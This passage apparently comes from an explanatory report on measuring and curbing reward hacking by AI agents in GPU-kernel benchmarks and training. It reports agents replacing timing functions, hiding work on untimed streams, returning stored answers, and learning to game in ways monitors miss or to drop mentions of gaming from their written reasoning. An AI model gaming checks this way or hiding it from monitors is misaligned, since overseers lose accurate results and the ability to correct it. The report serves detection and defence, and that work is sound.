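METR doesn't make this calculation. With so few cases, a single verdict can change the estimate. If the monitor had missed one of the two shared runs, the estimate would be 3 × 3 ÷ 1 = 9, with four runs missed by both methods. If it had instead caught the run that only the score search found, the estimate would be 3 × 5 ÷ 3 = 5, with none missed.

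The calculation also assumes that a run the score search misses is no harder than any other for the monitor to find. Suppose there were 20 gamed runs, 6 blatant and 14 subtle. The score search catches half of the blatant ones, the monitor catches two-thirds of them, and neither catches any subtle ones. On average, the search would find three runs and the monitor four, with two found by both, which matches what METR observed. The calculation would still estimate six gamed runs in total, however many subtle ones there were.

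If each method mainly catches a different kind of gaming, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. More likely, both methods mainly catch blatant cases, which makes the estimate too low. The five confirmed runs are the only firm minimum.

An auditor could avoid the assumption by having people read a random sample of the runs that neither method flagged. This depends on the readers judging the runs correctly, which METR expects to become harder. Some cases are easy because the model describes its strategy, but others already require familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code.

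### What SOL-ExecBench rejected

Lin and colleagues combined runtime checks with a language model's reading of the code to screen their agents' submissions to SOL-ExecBench. They rejected 589, or 14.5% of the total:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in a smaller number format than the task allows | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
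| Hiding work on untimed streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other, such as hiding work on extra threads | 29 | 0.7% |

The largest category is also the most debatable, because a kernel that computes in FP16 still does all the work, and Lin and colleagues accept smaller formats on some problems. There is no similar defence for replacing a timing function. Without the largest category, the rejection rate would be about 8%.

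The 14.5% is a share of submissions, so it doesn't show how many agents gamed their results or on how many problems. Each agent could submit repeatedly, and later agents could build on earlier solutions that had passed the checks. The rate also excludes any gamed kernels the checks missed and includes any legitimate kernels they rejected.

Lin and colleagues save human review for kernels that are about to become a new scoring baseline. A mistake there would be especially harmful, because a gamed baseline would lower the score of every later honest result on that problem. Suppose a problem has a hardware bound of 50 and an honest baseline of 100. A submission with a runtime of 75 has an SOL score of 0.67. If a gamed kernel with a false runtime of 60 became the baseline, the same submission would score 10 / (25 + 10) = 0.29.

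### KernelGuard before and after

Participants in a public competition have their own reasons to win, unlike the agents in SOL-ExecBench, which worked for the people who ran the benchmark. *KernelBot* is an open-source platform that hosts competitions for writing GPU code. Its evaluation code is public, and some submissions exploited it by manipulating the timer or recording physically impossible scores. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes the defence they added.

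KernelGuard combines three checks. The first uses rules, initially written by experts, to recognize known tricks in the code. The second compares the result with a conservative hardware bound. In the third, a language model with access to tools looks for other tricks. When the model is highly confident that it has found one, the finding becomes a new rule. A program can then recognize the trick without running the model again, and people can inspect the rule.

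This arrangement can also make a mistake permanent. If the model wrongly flags a legitimate technique as gaming, the new rule will reject every kernel that uses it. Testing each proposed rule on submissions that people have already cleared would catch some of these errors.

Baslak and colleagues counted gamed submissions in three competitions for AMD chips over 32 days. Before they added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were gamed. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 submissions (0.37%) were gamed.

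This drop is too large to be sampling noise, but it could have several causes. Participants may have stopped gaming because it no longer worked, or switched to tricks that KernelGuard doesn't recognize. The mix of participants may also have changed, which could shift the rate because one agent can submit the same trick many times. If a single agent had made 2,000 of the gamed submissions before the change, its departure alone would have lowered the rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

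The detected rate is the true rate multiplied by the detector's recall. If people were still gaming as often as before, the drop would mean that recall had fallen to about a tenth of its earlier level. That is possible when participants can adapt, but it would mean roughly 3% of submissions were gamed without being detected. Reading 100 randomly chosen submissions that KernelGuard had passed would be a good test. If 3% of those it passed were gamed, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one.

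Switching the defence on at different times in the three competitions would help test the other explanations. If gaming fell in each competition just after the defence was switched on there, a change in the participants would be a less likely cause.

The released version of KernelGuard has a default profile and a strict one for "higher-recall review". Having both makes sense because the right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged submission. A person can dismiss the strict profile's extra false alarms, but an automatic rejection could exclude an honest participant.

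### Correcting the result

Once a reviewer confirms gaming, the reported result needs correcting. METR regularly looks for gamed runs that achieved a good score and excludes them from its capability results, though it acknowledges that it may miss some. Excluding these runs can still overstate the agent's ability.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It honestly solves 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, games 30 hard ones and fails the rest.

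| Treatment of the 30 gamed tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as successes | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Exclude | 50 of 70 = 71% |
| Count as failures | 50 of 100 = 50% |

Excluding the gamed tasks removes most of the hard ones, on which the agent's honest success rate was low. There is some evidence that agents game harder tasks more. Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that gaming took over in all of their unmonitored training runs on hard programming problems but in only 60% of those on easier ones.

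The best correction is to close the loophole and run the task again. If that is too expensive, the auditor can publish the rate under each treatment, along with the number of gamed runs.

A result that is already public needs a public correction. The current version of *CUDA-L1* gives both the inflated speedup and the corrected one, so anyone who cited the old figure can replace it.

### Repairing the harness

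Correcting one result leaves the loophole open for the next agent, so the maintainer should also patch it. They should then rerun the gamed submission to confirm that it fails, and run known honest solutions to confirm that they still pass. Older results may also need rescoring, since earlier agents could have used the same loophole unnoticed.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates much of this process with a loop that looks for exploits, patches the code that checks the answers, and tests whether honest solutions still pass. The paper found that 323 of 1,968 agent benchmark tasks (16%) could be gamed.

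Maintainers can also look for loopholes before release. Lin and colleagues ran their optimizing agent on every candidate problem and dropped those where it could get a large speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in the specification.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) suggests another way to find loopholes. Developers usually train a model by adjusting its internal weights, which people can't read. Biddulph and Carroll instead had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions and kept the versions that earned more reward. When a version led to frequent gaming, its instructions often described the trick in plain language. Ordinary training also took roughly 20–160 times as many calls to the model being optimized as this search did.

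A developer could use such a search to learn what a reward encourages before starting an expensive training run. But the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers chose tricks that a model could carry out without written reasoning, and in most experiments they told the second model to look for gaming strategies.

Repairs can restrict honest work too. Lin and colleagues closed one loophole by banning multiple streams, although some legitimate programs use them to run work in parallel. They accept this restriction because the large language-model kernels they care about gain little from parallel streams. Their harness also relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which can put kernels written without PyTorch at a disadvantage when a task needs more than half of the GPU's memory.

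### Repair or punishment

If the agent is still in training, its developer can also lower the reward whenever a monitor detects gaming, but METR advises against relying on this. The penalty makes detected gaming less rewarding than honest work, but undetected gaming still earns the full reward. Training may therefore teach the model to game less, to game in ways the monitor misses, or both.

The monitor alone can't distinguish these outcomes, because its flags become rarer in all of them. METR also sees some value in how obvious current gaming is, because it gives developers an early warning. Models often describe what they are doing, and their code tends to fail in ways that are easy to notice. If the obvious cases disappeared after training with penalties, METR would want more checking.

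METR prefers to use the monitor to find exploits and then patch the scoring function. A patched exploit no longer raises the score, whether or not anyone detects the attempt. METR calls this approach more robust but more difficult.

Developers can't always fix the flaw that allows gaming. A programmer can fix a faulty timer, but when the reward comes from people's approval, as it does in much chatbot training, a developer can't patch people's tendency to like agreement. A monitor may also detect a new exploit before anyone has written a patch. If developers do nothing, training continues to reward gaming, which Wong and colleagues warn can spread from simple tricks to more complex ones.

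Wong and colleagues studied how to design such penalties. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three settings where it could earn reward improperly: by overwriting the tests for a program, by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or by filling a biography with invented facts. They repeated each experiment ten times. The monitor was either a larger language model that judged the output or a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity.

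Simple arithmetic shows why a penalty might work. In the programming setting, a solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, so successful gaming earned 3.5. A flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

- Gaming: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- An honest attempt with a 35% chance of passing: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

With a more accurate monitor, honest work gets a higher average reward than gaming. But if the monitor is right only 80% of the time, gaming averages 1.1 and an honest attempt 0.95. Easier problems help because they raise the average reward for honest work. With a 60% chance of passing, an honest attempt would average 1.7 even with the weaker monitor.

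This calculation treats the monitor's accuracy as fixed, but in practice it wasn't. Most runs with an ordinary judge or probe still ended in gaming, because the model learned to produce gamed solutions that the monitor didn't flag. Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones that used the right answers with errors added at random. Artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, because random errors gave the model no pattern to learn.

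A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. All the judges Wong and colleagues tried had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less gaming.

Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the gaming, and heavier ones reduced it but gave the model a stronger incentive to learn to avoid detection. The most aggressive setup caused 40% of runs to break down, in which the model returned only wrong answers.

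Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged attempts from training so that they earn neither reward nor penalty. Screening removed one form of evasion when the monitor was a probe, although some runs still learned to game. It had no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

In the other two settings, the researchers then combined a lower threshold for a flag, easier problems in place of hard ones, and either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. In the medical setting, gaming fell by 22–23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography setting, the improved judge reduced gaming by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

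An auditor should raise the threshold when gaming is rare and every flag needs human review. A developer can tolerate more false alarms during training, and so can use a lower threshold, because each one only lowers the reward for one of many thousands of attempts.

These results reasonably support using carefully designed penalties when a developer can't repair the reward. But they come from one small model and three known loopholes, and no method fully removed gaming without some loss of performance. Wong and colleagues describe better monitoring as "not a substitute for careful environment design".

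### When gaming becomes harder to see

Qwen3-4B produced no written reasoning in these experiments. Penalties raise a further problem for models that do reason in writing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that penalizing a model when its reasoning revealed gaming could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the gaming.

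Google published a more recent example in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

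| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to gaming in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with gaming | Rose by 26% |
| Share of gamed solutions whose reasoning didn't mention the gaming | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that gaming had increased, but an auditor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

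A rough calculation combines the last two rows. Suppose 100 solutions were gamed at the start, and the reasoning left the gaming unmentioned in 11 of them. If the 26% rise in associated features meant 26% more gaming, 126 solutions would be gamed at the end, with the gaming unmentioned in 46. The number of mentioned cases would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number of unmentioned cases roughly quadrupled. These counts are illustrative because the features are only signs of gaming.

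Reading the reasoning was still useful at the end of the run, since it mentioned the gaming in almost two-thirds of cases. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Google gives this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it informative. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori, Marks and colleagues in which penalizing only the output could also make the reasoning less revealing. Biddulph and Carroll found that models trained on a flawed reward often gamed it without mentioning it, even though the reward did not target their reasoning. The models used tricks simple enough to carry out without reasoning.

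A monitor kept out of training to measure how much gaming remains can still lose accuracy as the model trains. Wong and colleagues showed outputs from three of their runs to three other judges. The accuracy of the judge used in training had fallen by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy had fallen by 30–34%, although the model had never trained against them. Where the task allows it, a rerun on held-out inputs is a better measure of remaining gaming, because it tests whether the answer is right instead of whether the output looks suspicious.
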